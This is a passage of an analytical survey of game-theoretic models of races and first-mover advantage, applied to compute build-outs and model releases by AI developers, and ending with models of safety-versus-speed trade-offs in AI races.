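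The outcome is less predictable when the gap is one step. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 10 and two steps cost 30. The leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the follower expected the leader to take one step, it would sprint to force a tie, which gives it a 50% chance at the prize. If it expected the leader to sprint, it would quit, but then the leader wouldn't need to sprint. In equilibrium, the leader sprints with 40% probability and otherwise takes one step, while the follower sprints with 40% probability and otherwise quits. The follower wins 12% of the time and breaks even on average, and the leader's expected profit is 70.

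A larger prize prolongs the competition only when the follower is less than two steps behind. Faster information makes the follower quit at a smaller gap, and with no delay, any gap is enough. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a related effect in a model of AI developers, in which a longer delay before new capabilities become visible lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond.

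A follower can also change its method instead of quitting. In Kim and Poggi's *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (2025), firms can develop a product with an old technology or first look for a better one. Suppose the monthly hazard rate for finishing the product is 0.03 with the old technology and 0.10 with the new one, and the monthly rate for finding the new one is 0.07. Searching first and then developing the product takes about 24 months on average, compared with 33 using the old technology, so both firms begin by searching. Once one of them finds the new technology, the other has a 21% chance of winning if it keeps searching and 23% if it switches to the old technology. Switching is better, but the firm can respond this way only if it knows about its rival's discovery.

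### When the firms are unequal

Fudenberg and his colleagues assume that the firms are equally efficient. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, let them differ in efficiency, distance from the finish, how much they value the prize and how heavily they discount the future. In their model, the winner often behaves exactly as it would without a rival, and competition affects its pace only in the first stage of the race, if at all.

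In Vickers's explanation, the firms take turns to move, and each can see the other's position. One firm is usually strong enough to outdo any effort its rival could sustain, so the rival does not try. The order of moves matters only when the two are closely matched. In that case, the firm that moves first advances quickly to a position from which its rival cannot catch it, then continues at its own pace.

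He also works out where one firm's winning positions end and the other's begin, for an example in which the turns follow each other very quickly. His two firms are equally efficient, but the same method works for unequal ones. If doubling a firm's speed quadruples its spending per month, and both firms discount the future equally, the dividing line is

slow firm's remaining work / fast firm's remaining work = relative efficiency × √(relative value of the prize)

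Relative efficiency here is the slow firm's progress divided by the fast firm's when both spend at the same rate. If it is 0.8 and the prize is worth the same to both, the slow firm wins when it has less than 80% as much work left as its rival. It therefore needs to have done just over a fifth of the project before the fast firm starts, the same threshold as in the race with a fixed amount of work. Unlike in that race, the losing firm doesn't compete, so the slow firm gives up if it has done slightly less than a fifth and faces no competition if it has done slightly more. Without any head start, it could still win if the prize were worth more than about 1.6 times as much to it as to the fast firm.

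### How effort changes during the race

Races end this abruptly only if firms can work out who will win. When progress is partly random, a follower may keep competing but with less effort. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both make more effort as the gap narrows.

Vickers's thesis has a worked example in which two equally efficient firms race to complete three stages, each choosing its hazard rate at every point in the race. If the prize is worth 1 and a hazard rate of x costs x²/2 per unit of time, the firms choose the rates below. The last column follows from those rates.

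| Stages left for leader and follower | Leader's rate | Follower's rate | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 77% |
| 2 and 2 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 1 and 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |

Effort peaks when the firms are level with one stage left. A leader two stages ahead eases off because its rival has almost stopped trying. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found a similar pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader works harder than the follower and both increase their effort if the follower draws level.

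A head start is worth more when the follower gets discouraged and slows down more than the leader. If both firms always worked at the same rate, a firm that started this race with two stages left would beat a rival with three left 69% of the time. With the slowdown, the leader wins 77% of the time. Even if rates were fixed, the follower would have to work about 1.6 times as fast as the leader to have even odds.

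Many markets have no finish line because firms keep improving their products. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) that Aghion and colleagues (2001) built step-by-step innovation into a model of economic growth. Under this kind of innovation, a follower has to catch up with the leader before it can overtake. A firm two steps behind therefore needs three successes to take the lead, even if the leader makes no progress. If it could leapfrog by building directly on the best existing technology, it would need only one.

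### Does the incumbent or the challenger try harder?

A firm's effort also depends on what it already sells. Gilbert and Newbery (1982) argued that an incumbent has more reason than a challenger to win a patent that would let the challenger into the incumbent's market. They treated the patent race as an auction, in which the firm willing to spend the most wins.

In a market where the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 10, a monopolist earns 2,025, while two equal competitors earn 900 each. The challenger would pay up to 900 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 1,125, because it would lose that much profit if the challenger entered. It can outbid the challenger because competition lowers the industry's total profit from 2,025 to 1,800.

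The argument weakens when there are several ways into the market. Vickers points out that the incumbent has to block all of them, while the challenger needs only one. With two equally good patents available, the incumbent would have to spend 900 on each, or 1,800 in total, to protect 1,125 of profit, so it would do better to let the challenger in.

But an incumbent may not need to finish the race. In a second model that Vickers developed with Harris, the incumbent only wants to stop the challenger from winning. It can do this by staying where it could credibly finish first if the challenger made a move. The challenger may then give up even if it is closer to the finish, more efficient and keener to win than the incumbent is to stop it.

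Reinganum (1983) reached the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery about major innovations. In her model, discovery is memoryless and the winner's product completely replaces the old one. Either firm would gain the same monopoly by winning, but the incumbent is already earning money from the old product. Working harder would end those earnings sooner, so the incumbent puts in less effort than the challenger.

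For example, suppose the new product earns 1 a month forever and the old one earns 0.5 a month until someone makes the discovery. Both firms discount the future at 1% a month, and a monthly hazard rate of x costs 5,000x² a month. The challenger then chooses a hazard rate of about 0.0080 and the incumbent about 0.0062, which gives the challenger a 56% chance of winning.

Reinganum attributed their different results to uncertainty about when the discovery will come. Gilbert and Newbery replied that the order of moves mattered, because they had assumed the incumbent could commit to its spending first, whereas her firms chose simultaneously. They constructed an example in which the firms chose simultaneously and the research involved no uncertainty, and the challenger was still more likely to win.

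Vickers concluded that both assumptions matter. The incumbent's wish to prolong its current profits comes from the uncertain timing, since extra effort in the auction doesn't simply bring the discovery forward. But certainty alone does not guarantee that the incumbent wins, and moving first does not help it when both firms lose whatever they spend. If the incumbent commits first, it has to spend 900 in the example above to keep the challenger out. If the challenger commits first, it spends nothing because it expects to be outspent, and the incumbent wins for almost nothing.

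The size of the innovation determines which motive is stronger. A challenger with a product no better than the existing one threatens the incumbent's monopoly without offering either firm much new profit, so the incumbent has more reason to spend. As the innovation gets closer to replacing the old product entirely, the two firms' gains from winning become more equal. The incumbent's existing profits then give it a reason to go more slowly that the challenger doesn't have.

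## Who moves first when no one sets the order?

The models discussed so far fix the order of moves in advance. No one assigns turns to AI developers, and each can sign a chip contract, release a model or drop a research project at any time, so the order depends on the firms' own choices. Each firm weighs what it would gain by moving early against what it would lose if its rival moved early too.

### Announcing a time to move

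Hamilton and Slutsky (1990) proposed two games for studying this problem, and later work has relied heavily on both. In the first, each firm announces whether it will act early or late and must then do so. If one picks early and the other late, the late firm sees the early firm's action before choosing its own. If both pick the same time, they act simultaneously.

Take again the two developers that sell interchangeable models at unit costs of 10 and 22. Their profits under each order of play now become the payoffs from choosing a time:

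| | Slow firm goes early | Slow firm goes late |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast firm goes early** | fast 1,156, slow 484 | fast 1,300.5, slow 182.25 |
| **Fast firm goes late** | fast 812.25, slow 544.5 | fast 1,156, slow 484 |

Each firm earns more by going early, whatever the other does, so both go early and move simultaneously. Neither gets the leader's profit, but a firm that waited would become the follower and earn less.

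In the contest for one prize, the slow firm again does better by going early, whatever its rival does. The fast firm expects this and prefers to follow, so it goes late, and both are better off than if they moved at the same time. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi credit this result to Baik and Shogren (1992) and Leininger (1993), who found it independently. The result requires a prize of fixed value. Hoffmann and Rota Graziosi show that when effort reduces the prize's value, both firms may choose to move at the same time. If that reduction is the only cost of effort, the theory no longer predicts a single leader.

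The result also depends on what the firms want. Gao, Lu and Wang (2025) let coaches who care only about the chance of winning choose the timing. The stronger side's chance is always highest when it moves first. In the example, the fast firm wins 75% of the time if it leads, 67% if it follows and 60% if both move at once. If the firms cared only about winning, the fast firm would want to move at a different time from its rival, while the slow firm would want to move at the same time, so there is no equilibrium in which both choose their timing with certainty. Instead, the fast firm goes early 31% of the time and the slow firm 69%. A developer that wants the breakthrough almost regardless of research costs may be closer to this case than to the one in which the slow firm reliably leads.

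People do not always follow the theory, even in the simple output game. In the experiment in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, participants announced a production period and then produced in that order. In theory, both should choose the first period, but a substantial share chose the second.

### Committing without knowing whether the rival will

In Hamilton and Slutsky's second game, each firm can commit to an output in the first period or wait until the second, without announcing its choice beforehand. A firm that waits will see any commitment its rival has made, but one that commits in the first period must do so without knowing whether its rival is committing too.

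Suppose each developer either commits to the output it would choose as leader (51 for the fast firm, 33 for the slow one) or waits:

| | Slow firm commits to 33 | Slow firm waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast firm commits to 51** | fast 306, slow −198 | fast 1,300.5, slow 182.25 |
| **Fast firm waits** | fast 812.25, slow 544.5 | fast 1,156, slow 484 |

If both commit, they produce so much that the price falls to 16, below the slow firm's cost. The table has two equilibria in which neither firm randomizes, one with each firm as leader. Hamilton and Slutsky could not say which to expect.

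Van Damme and Hurkens compare the risks each firm takes by committing. The fast firm should commit only if it is at least 78% sure that the slow firm will wait, because it stands to lose about 3.5 units of profit for each unit it could gain. The slow firm stands to lose about 6.3 units for each unit it could gain, so it needs to be 86% sure. Harsanyi and Selten (1988) argued that players who are unsure which of two equilibria to expect will settle on the less risky one, a criterion called risk dominance. Here, the less risky equilibrium is the one in which the fast firm leads.

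In the full game, the firms can commit to any output, so comparing only two options for each firm can mislead. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore trace how each firm's beliefs would adjust from an initial state of doubt, and they reach the same answer as the two-option comparison. At the start of that process, the slow firm has more reason to be cautious than the fast firm does. It thinks its rival is less likely to wait, expects a larger commitment from it, and is less certain how large that commitment will be. This uncertainty favours waiting, because a firm that waits can adapt to its rival's output.

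However, this prediction depends on how many periods firms have to commit in. With one more period, the slow firm leads instead. The fast firm can safely let the first period pass, because it will lead in the second if the slow firm has not moved. The slow firm foresees this and commits at once. Each further period changes the leader again. Van Damme and Hurkens took this as a sign that a fixed list of dates is a poor model of commitment, and it is particularly poor for developers who can sign a contract on any day.

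Uncertain demand gives firms another reason to wait. In a model by Spencer and Brander (1992), which van Damme and Hurkens describe, two similar firms both commit early if demand is fairly predictable and wait otherwise. If one firm knows much more about future demand than the other, it may lead. Sadanand and Sadanand (1996) found that a large firm facing many small ones commits, while the small ones stay flexible. Both results could favour an AI developer with a large customer base, but for reasons unrelated to its cost of serving each customer.

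In *Endogenous price leadership*, van Damme and Hurkens (1998) find that the low-cost firm also leads when the firms compete on price. Each firm would rather follow, but waiting is riskier for the low-cost firm, so it sets its price first. If the cost gap is small, the high-cost firm earns the larger profit.

Fonseca, Huck and Normann (2005), in *Playing Cournot although they shouldn't*, tested the commit-or-wait game with firms of unequal cost. The most common outcome was simultaneous play, and average output was about what theory predicts for it. The lower-cost firm, which corresponds to the faster producer, did not usually lead, although the argument from risk gives a reason to expect it to.

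### The rush to be early

In the games above, firms choose how much to produce at one of a few dates. Often the decision is when to move. A developer might wait for cheaper chips before entering a new market, but if it waits too long, its rival will enter first.

Suppose two identical developers can each build a data centre for a new service that will have customers for the next 200 weeks. The first to build earns 10 a week while it is alone. Once both have built, each earns 4 a week. Until week 100, the cost of building in week t is

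100 + 0.1 × (100 − t)²

which falls from 1,100 at the start to 350 in week 50 and 140 in week 80. The second builder does best to wait until week 80, when another week's delay would no longer save it the 4 it could be earning. A first builder that had no fear of its rival would choose week 50, when delay no longer saves 10 a week. It would earn 300 alone and 480 alongside its rival, and after the cost of building it would keep 430. The second builder would keep 480 − 140 = 340. Arriving first is worth 90.

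That outcome is an equilibrium if each firm has to fix its date in advance, as in Reinganum's 1981 model of firms adopting a new technology, but not if firms can act at any moment. A firm that expects its rival to build in week 50 would rather build in week 49 than come second. The rival would then prefer week 48, and the undercutting continues until week 20, when building costs 740. The first builder then keeps 600 + 480 − 740 = 340, exactly as much as the second. Compared with building in week 50, it spends 390 more to have the market to itself for another 30 weeks, which are worth only 300.

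Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) showed in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* that the threat of pre-emption equalises the two firms' profits in this way. The result does not hold in general with more than two firms. They also found that if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms adopt late.

When one firm is faster, it can keep much of the advantage that equal firms would use up in the race to arrive first. Suppose the slow firm can serve fewer customers and would earn only 8 a week alone. It would then rather come second than build before week 40. The fast firm only has to build just before week 40, which leaves it with about 420, so it keeps 80 of the 90. If the slow firm would earn only 6 a week alone, it would rather come second until week 60. The fast firm can then build at its own best date, week 50, and keep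 the whole 90. In this game, a faster rate therefore makes a firm more likely to arrive first and makes arriving first more profitable.

Copying delays the rush. If the second builder can save 50 by learning from the first, going first gives less of an advantage, and the rush between two equal firms begins in week 30 instead of week 20. Each firm then keeps 390, so copying also raises the profit of the firm that is copied. If the saving is more than 90, each firm prefers to wait for the other to go first, whatever the date.

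Leung and Kwok find something similar in a research race between an established firm and a challenger. In their model, once both firms are doing research, knowledge that passes between them changes their hazard rates of discovery. The effect can be negative, for example if the firms compete for the same researchers. When it is positive, because researchers talk, publish or change jobs, pre-emption never occurs. The firms then start together if their starting costs are fairly close, and otherwise one starts before the other. A high chance of quick success makes starting first valuable again, and can rule out a simultaneous start even when a lot of knowledge passes between the firms.

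The incentive can also change direction over time. In *Quick or Persistent?*, Steg and Thijssen (2015) model two firms that compete away each other's profits in one market. Either can pay to switch to a new market, which would give each firm a monopoly. The value of the two markets varies randomly. When the new market is much better, both firms rush to switch. When switching is worthwhile but a monopoly in the old market would be better still, each firm hopes the other will leave, and each switches at a random time. In simulations from one starting point, many paths passed through such a period of waiting before ending in a rush. Two developers might similarly hold back from a costly new product for months, each hoping to learn from the other's attempt, and then both hurry once demand looks strong.

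### When the follower has an imperfect view

The main reply to Bagwell's result, that slight errors in the follower's view remove the leader's advantage, depends on letting firms randomise.

The experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* used a small game that shows how the reply works. The leader can expand or hold back, and the follower can give way or stand firm. These are the payoffs in German marks:

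| | Follower gives way | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | leader 4.80, follower 2.40 | leader 1.60, follower 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | leader 6.40, follower 3.20 | leader 3.20, follower 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader expands, the follower gives way and the leader gets 4.80. If both choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does, so the follower stands firm and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower instead gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time, the only equilibrium without randomness is the one in which the leader gets 3.20, as Bagwell found.

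Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) point out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that there is always another equilibrium, close to the outcome when the follower sees the leader's move perfectly. In this game, the leader expands 99% of the time. The follower gives way when it gets a report of expansion. A report of holding back is equally likely to be true or false, because the leader holds back about as often as the report is wrong. The follower is then indifferent between giving way and not, and gives way 49% of the time. Because the leader sometimes holds back, the follower has a reason to take reports seriously. The leader gets 4.78 on average, almost the full 4.80. If the report is wrong 10% of the time, the leader still gets 4.60.

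In a third equilibrium, the leader mostly holds back, so theory alone does not settle which outcome to expect. Experienced players came close to the equilibrium that favours the leader. With a 1% error rate, 13 of 20 leaders expanded in the first round and 19 of 20 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, 3 of 11 expanded in the first round of a longer session and 9 of 11 in each of the last three rounds. Followers believed the reports they received, and leaders learned to expect this. Followers ignored a report of expansion only 7.5% of the time, while those with a perfect view defied an actual expansion slightly more often, at 10.4%.

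Morgan and Várdy's result about the cost of seeing a rival's effort also holds when the firms choose their own timing, so the slow firm's wish to lead then has no effect. But this result, too, requires the players to be very rational. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that a small cost of observation removes the value of commitment in many standard games if everyone is fully rational, but that the value returns if people sometimes make mistakes. This is partly because a follower who thinks the leader might make a mistake has a reason to check what the leader did.

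A developer can also make a vague commitment, binding itself to a minimum capacity or a range and choosing the exact amount later. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier show in *The Limits of Commitment* that when the leader can only choose one of a set of adjoining ranges, its payoff lies between those of simultaneous play and full leadership. With options that don't form such a set, it can do worse than in simultaneous play.

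### OpenAI's memo and the case of data centres

These models suggest that a decision by an AI developer works like a move in a sequential game if rivals find out about it early enough to respond and it would be hard to undo. If either condition fails, simultaneous play is the better model.

Data centres are natural candidates for a sequential game because they take years to build and are hard to hide. In an April 2026 memo obtained by Bloomberg, OpenAI told investors that it could keep up with demand better than Anthropic because it had built early and aggressively, when critics thought it was spending too much (The Decoder, *OpenAI tells investors its infrastructure gives it an edge over Anthropic*). Tangermann's *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* gives the figures. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of computing capacity in 2025 and Anthropic had 1.4. OpenAI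 planned to have 30 GW by 2030, put Anthropic's plans at 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027, and called its own build-up "materially ahead and widening".

The two targets are for different years, so they do not show a widening gap. If OpenAI grew at a constant percentage rate from 1.9 GW to 30 GW, it would have between 5.7 and 7.5 GW at the end of 2027, depending on whether "by 2030" means the end or the start of that year. Neither figure is clearly above Anthropic's range. To be well ahead by then, OpenAI would have to build more of its capacity early.

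In the output model, the follower cuts back when the leader expands, but Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was making its largest compute commitment so far, and pointed to a new deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. According to The Decoder, Anthropic signed that deal in the same week that OpenAI sent the memo. The deal can hardly have been a reply to the memo, and simultaneous play better describes decisions made so close together. Even over a longer period, expansion by Anthropic would not prove that OpenAI's building had no effect. Anthropic said that it was keeping pace with demand, and rising demand can offset a follower's cutback. In the output example, the slow firm makes 13.5 units when the fast firm makes 51. If customers' willingness to pay rose so that the price was 200 minus total output, the slow firm would make 38 units even if the fast firm doubled its output to 102,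 but it would make more if the fast firm did not expand.

The memo also announced a plan that OpenAI could change. OpenAI said it would spend $600 billion on infrastructure through 2030, which Tangermann notes is less than half of what it first promised. In the week of the memo, it paused a data centre project in the United Kingdom, citing energy costs and regulation. Tangermann also cites reports that companies were delaying or cancelling about half of the data centres due to open in the United States, partly because electrical components were scarce. Rivals that know this will give less weight to announced capacity. They have more reason to react to a signed contract for power or chips, and still more to a data centre under construction.

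Rivals also see the total more clearly than the details. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over time in terms of electrical power. For the others, Epoch relies on sources such as financial filings and its own analysis of large data centres. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100e. That uncertainty is far greater than the 10% error rate in the experiment.

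### What renting does to a commitment

Even a finished data centre commits its owner less than it seems to, because the owner can rent it to a rival. SpaceX, which now runs what was xAI, rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic. It also rents capacity to Google, according to Epoch AI.

The output example shows how much this matters. Suppose the fast firm's unit cost of 10 is all for chips, and the firm pays it when it builds. The slow firm sees the data centre, and then both firms decide how much to sell. The fast firm would like to convince its rival that it will sell 51 units. But if the rival gave way and made only 13.5, the fast firm would rather leave some chips idle and keep the price up. The most it can credibly promise to sell is about 41 units. What it can get for spare chips lowers that further:

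| What the fast firm can do with spare chips | Credible output | Fast firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but it can bind itself to sell 51 units | 51 | 1,300.5 |
| Nothing | 40.7 | 1,247 |
| Rent them out at half their cost | 37.3 | 1,207 |
| Rent them out at full cost | 34 | 1,156 |

In the last row, the fast firm gains nothing from building first compared with simultaneous play. Scarce chips and easily found tenants make a data centre a safe investment but a poor way to deter a rival.

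Renting out compute matters even more when the customer is a competitor. In its memo, OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and argued that Anthropic would run short. In the earlier example with a cap on the slow firm's output, that shortage was worth more to the fast firm than moving first. But OpenAI cannot preserve such a shortage alone, because a third company that has built more than it needs for its own models can rent the surplus to the developer that is short. OpenAI's head start in building therefore protects it only while no other company has spare chips.

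### Releases, training runs and research

A public release passes the first test easily. Rivals can try the model within hours and see results, not just effort, which is the condition under which Morgan and Várdy found that moving first keeps its value. Rivals also keep what they learned from the model even if the developer withdraws it. Announcing a model without releasing it reveals less. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a more capable model, Claude Mythos, and gave it only to selected partners, citing safety. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's memo was probably a response. If so, this was a short sequential game in which Anthropic showed a capability and OpenAI answered with a claim about capacity.

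OpenAI could not be sure, however, whether Anthropic was limiting access to its model for safety or because it was short of chips. Some observers doubted that Anthropic had enough chips to offer such a large model widely. The two explanations call for different replies. If Anthropic was short of chips, it would probably sell as much access as it could whatever OpenAI did. If it was holding the model back for safety, it could widen access once it was satisfied, and OpenAI's choices might affect when it did so.

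Training runs fail the first test because rivals seldom know a run's size or purpose in time to respond. A run is still a real commitment once it is under way, since the developer cannot recover the computation it has spent. Even after the Mythos announcement, outsiders were guessing at the model's size from a statement by Elon Musk about a model that xAI was training and from benchmarks shown by Nvidia. Musk's statement is an exception, since rivals learned of a run while it was still going on. A rival that believed him could have changed its plans, but would still have needed free chips and time to prepare a run.

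The choice of a research direction is even further from sequential play. Rivals usually learn of it late, through papers, conversations and people who change jobs, and the laboratory can easily change course the next month. Two laboratories may therefore pursue or neglect the same idea without either responding to the other. In this kind of competition, a laboratory benefits from getting results first, but not from choosing a direction first if nobody sees the choice.

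Developers also decide how much to reveal. A firm that wants its rival to build less should advertise its capacity, and one with a discovery that others could copy should keep it secret. OpenAI's openness about how many gigawatts it plans to use and the general secrecy about training runs fit this, although a company raising money has other reasons to talk about its size. A developer that finishes a model first but keeps it for its own use has not yet moved first in the strategic sense, because rivals can't respond to a model they don't know about. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer rivals take to learn of such a model, the harder it is for competitors to sustain mutual restraint.

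## What do models of AI races say about unequal developers?

In models of AI races, unlike older models of research races, a developer that hurries can cause a catastrophe that ruins its rivals as well as itself. Differences between developers can therefore change how careful each one is, as well as who wins. But few of these models give any developer a faster production rate. Some let developers go faster by skipping safety work, some give one developer a head start, and several assume that all developers are identical. Models with identical developers cannot show directly what a faster rate is worth, though one contains a formula that converts a difference in compute into months.

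### Speed gained by skipping safety

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers differ in speed only because some skip precautions. Two developers have to complete the same number of steps. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step per round. An unsafe one skips them and completes s steps per round, where s is greater than 1, but it may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. In each round, both developers choose at the same time whether to take precautions. Some start safe and then copy their rival's choice from the previous round.

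The trade-off is simplest when the prize for finishing is far larger than anything a developer earns on the way. If both are safe, they share the prize at the end of a full-length race. If both are unsafe, they share it after a race s times shorter, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p, where p is the risk of a setback. Safety therefore earns more per round when s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means

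p > 1 − 1/s

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, both do better by being safe when the risk is above 33%.

However, an unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize. Han and colleagues let developers imitate whichever strategy earns more, and found that safety spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in the example. Between 33% and 78%, developers would earn more if they were all safe, yet they drift towards unsafe development. Below 33%, they earn more by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm. That warning is based on the developers' own average earnings, which leave out harm to everyone else. In a very long race, the earnings from each round matter more than the final prize, and safe developers do better even at a risk of 60%.

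Players start level in this game, but a gap opens as soon as two players choose differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Domingos and Han in which people played a version of the game. Each round, both players secretly chose to advance 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely. Exploratory analyses linked later unsafe choices to whether a player was ahead or behind, the opponent's last move and the player's own first move. The rules give a player who is behind a reason to gamble, because only the winner can suffer the setback. Pham and colleagues also had seven AI models play the game. The models differed in how they responded to being ahead or behind, so the experiments do not support a single rule about how a gap affects caution.

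A developer can also save time by releasing a finished product before testing it properly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release now or test first. For illustration, suppose each firm's product has a 20% chance of being unsafe. A firm that releases now earns 10 if its product is safe and pays 60 in liability if it is not, an expected loss of 4. Testing shows for certain whether the product is safe. Safe products later share a market worth 100, split equally if the firms release at the same time and 70 to 30 in favor of the first if one releases earlier.

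If the products are so similar that either both are safe or neither is, a firm that releases first gains 0.8 × 20 = 16 and loses 4. Both firms therefore release early, so neither gains market share from the other and each ends up 4 worse off than if both had waited. Similarity makes the rush worse because a lead over a rival's product is worth something only if the rival's product is safe too. If the two risks were independent, releasing first would gain only 0.64 × 20 = 12.8.

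Choi and colleagues also find that firms can be too slow to release. If testing is unreliable and the products are similar, a rival's release is the best test available, so each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. As the chance that a product is unsafe rises, the firms go from rushing to releasing early too rarely. At still higher risk, neither firm would release early even if they cooperated. Both firms have a product ready from the start, so the model covers when to release a product but not how fast a firm can build one.

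### When one side is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), an early model of an AI race, a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions and still win. Each team has a given capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, and the team with the most left wins. Suppose full precautions reduce a team's capability by 10 points. A team that leads by 15 points can take them all and win whatever its rival does, but a team that leads by 4 would lose if its rival took none. Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this model.

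That reasoning works best when the weaker side has little chance of winning. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give the weaker side a real chance, and the effect of a gap becomes less simple. Two states each decide once, at the same time, whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work. The gap between the states combines computing power, research progress and GDP. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing in this model amounts to slow and completely safe development.

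Roussel and colleagues measure the harm of a catastrophe relative to the value of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The figures below come from their formulas for the case where the loser gets nothing and the stronger side usually wins.

| Frontrunner's chance of winning if both make the same choice | Cost above which both pausing is a possible outcome | Cost above which both pausing is the only outcome |
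|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Suppose the cost is 2. Two equal states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other. If the frontrunner's chance of winning is 73%, both race, because the laggard would race even if the frontrunner paused, and the frontrunner will not pause while the laggard races. If the frontrunner's chance is 88%, it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard still races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The risk of catastrophe is then 15% of 38%, or about 6%, compared with 15% when both race.

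In this example, a moderate gap is the most dangerous because it makes the laggard desperate without making the frontrunner secure. A large gap makes the frontrunner careful, but it makes a mutual pause harder to secure because the laggard gives up a bigger advantage by pausing than an equal rival would. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

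### From compute to arrival dates

Neither of those models explains how a gap arises. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) starts from compute, although its three developers all have the same amount. They simultaneously choose what share of their compute to put into research, and each keeps its share fixed throughout. Another 5% goes to safety work and the rest serves customers.

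The model begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, written F, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. Gan's law of progress is

speed of progress = φ(F) × (research share × compute)^ε

Here φ(F) is how productive research is at capability F. It rises tenfold over the period because better AI helps with the research. Gan sets ε to one half, so a developer needs four times as much research compute to go twice as fast. Each developer's compute doubles every six months, which doubles its speed at any given capability every year.

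Gan assumes that a developer with half its compute in research takes 18 months. It needs about 15 of them for the first half of the capability scale and only about 3 for the second. With a research share of x, the time T in months follows from

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5/x)

where 1.83 is 2^(18/12) − 1, the value that gives 18 months when x is 0.5. Cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months, to 22.1, because the slower developer has more compute by the time it reaches each later stage.

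Arriving earlier improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize. Its odds against any rival are

e^(0.075 × months ahead)

so each month of head start multiplies the odds by about 1.08, and a full year multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, instead of a third of the time. Arriving first helps but does not settle the matter, since customers may switch to a later model.

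### Why Gan's developers race

Faster development also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would leave every developer with nothing, because it gives safety research less time. Each developer weighs how much a month's delay would reduce that risk against what it would lose by waiting. Discounting makes a payoff one month later worth 0.25% less. If the three developers are level, falling a month behind also lowers a developer's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. Because the prize is worth three times as much as everything else the developer has at stake, this lower chance of winning reduces its expected payoff by about 2.5%.

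Each developer causes only a third of the total danger, so it will accept a month's delay only if the same delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added together) by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. A rule that sets the same research share for all developers changes nobody's chance of winning. Under it, they jointly gain from any month of delay that cuts the cumulative hazard by more than 0.25 points.

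| | Share of compute in research | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put half of their compute into research. Gan then used the model to calculate how much slower those developers would go under other rules. If the chance of catastrophe when racing is 25% instead of 75%, the best common rule puts 0.72% of compute into research, and the period lasts about 48 months by the arrival formula. Development under a common rule is still much slower than racing,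 but the 69-month figure depends on the very pessimistic assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe.

How much of the racing comes from the prize also depends on whether developers already take full account of the danger from their own research. If they don't, making the prize independent of speed removes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule. If they do, the same change removes only 39% of the difference. The prize and the ignored danger reinforce each other, because a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates gives more weight to everything it can gain from speed.

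Extra safety work does not slow these developers down. If all three have to spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they increase their research share to the remaining 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, whereas the same safety work under a common rule would reduce it to 4%.

### What less compute costs

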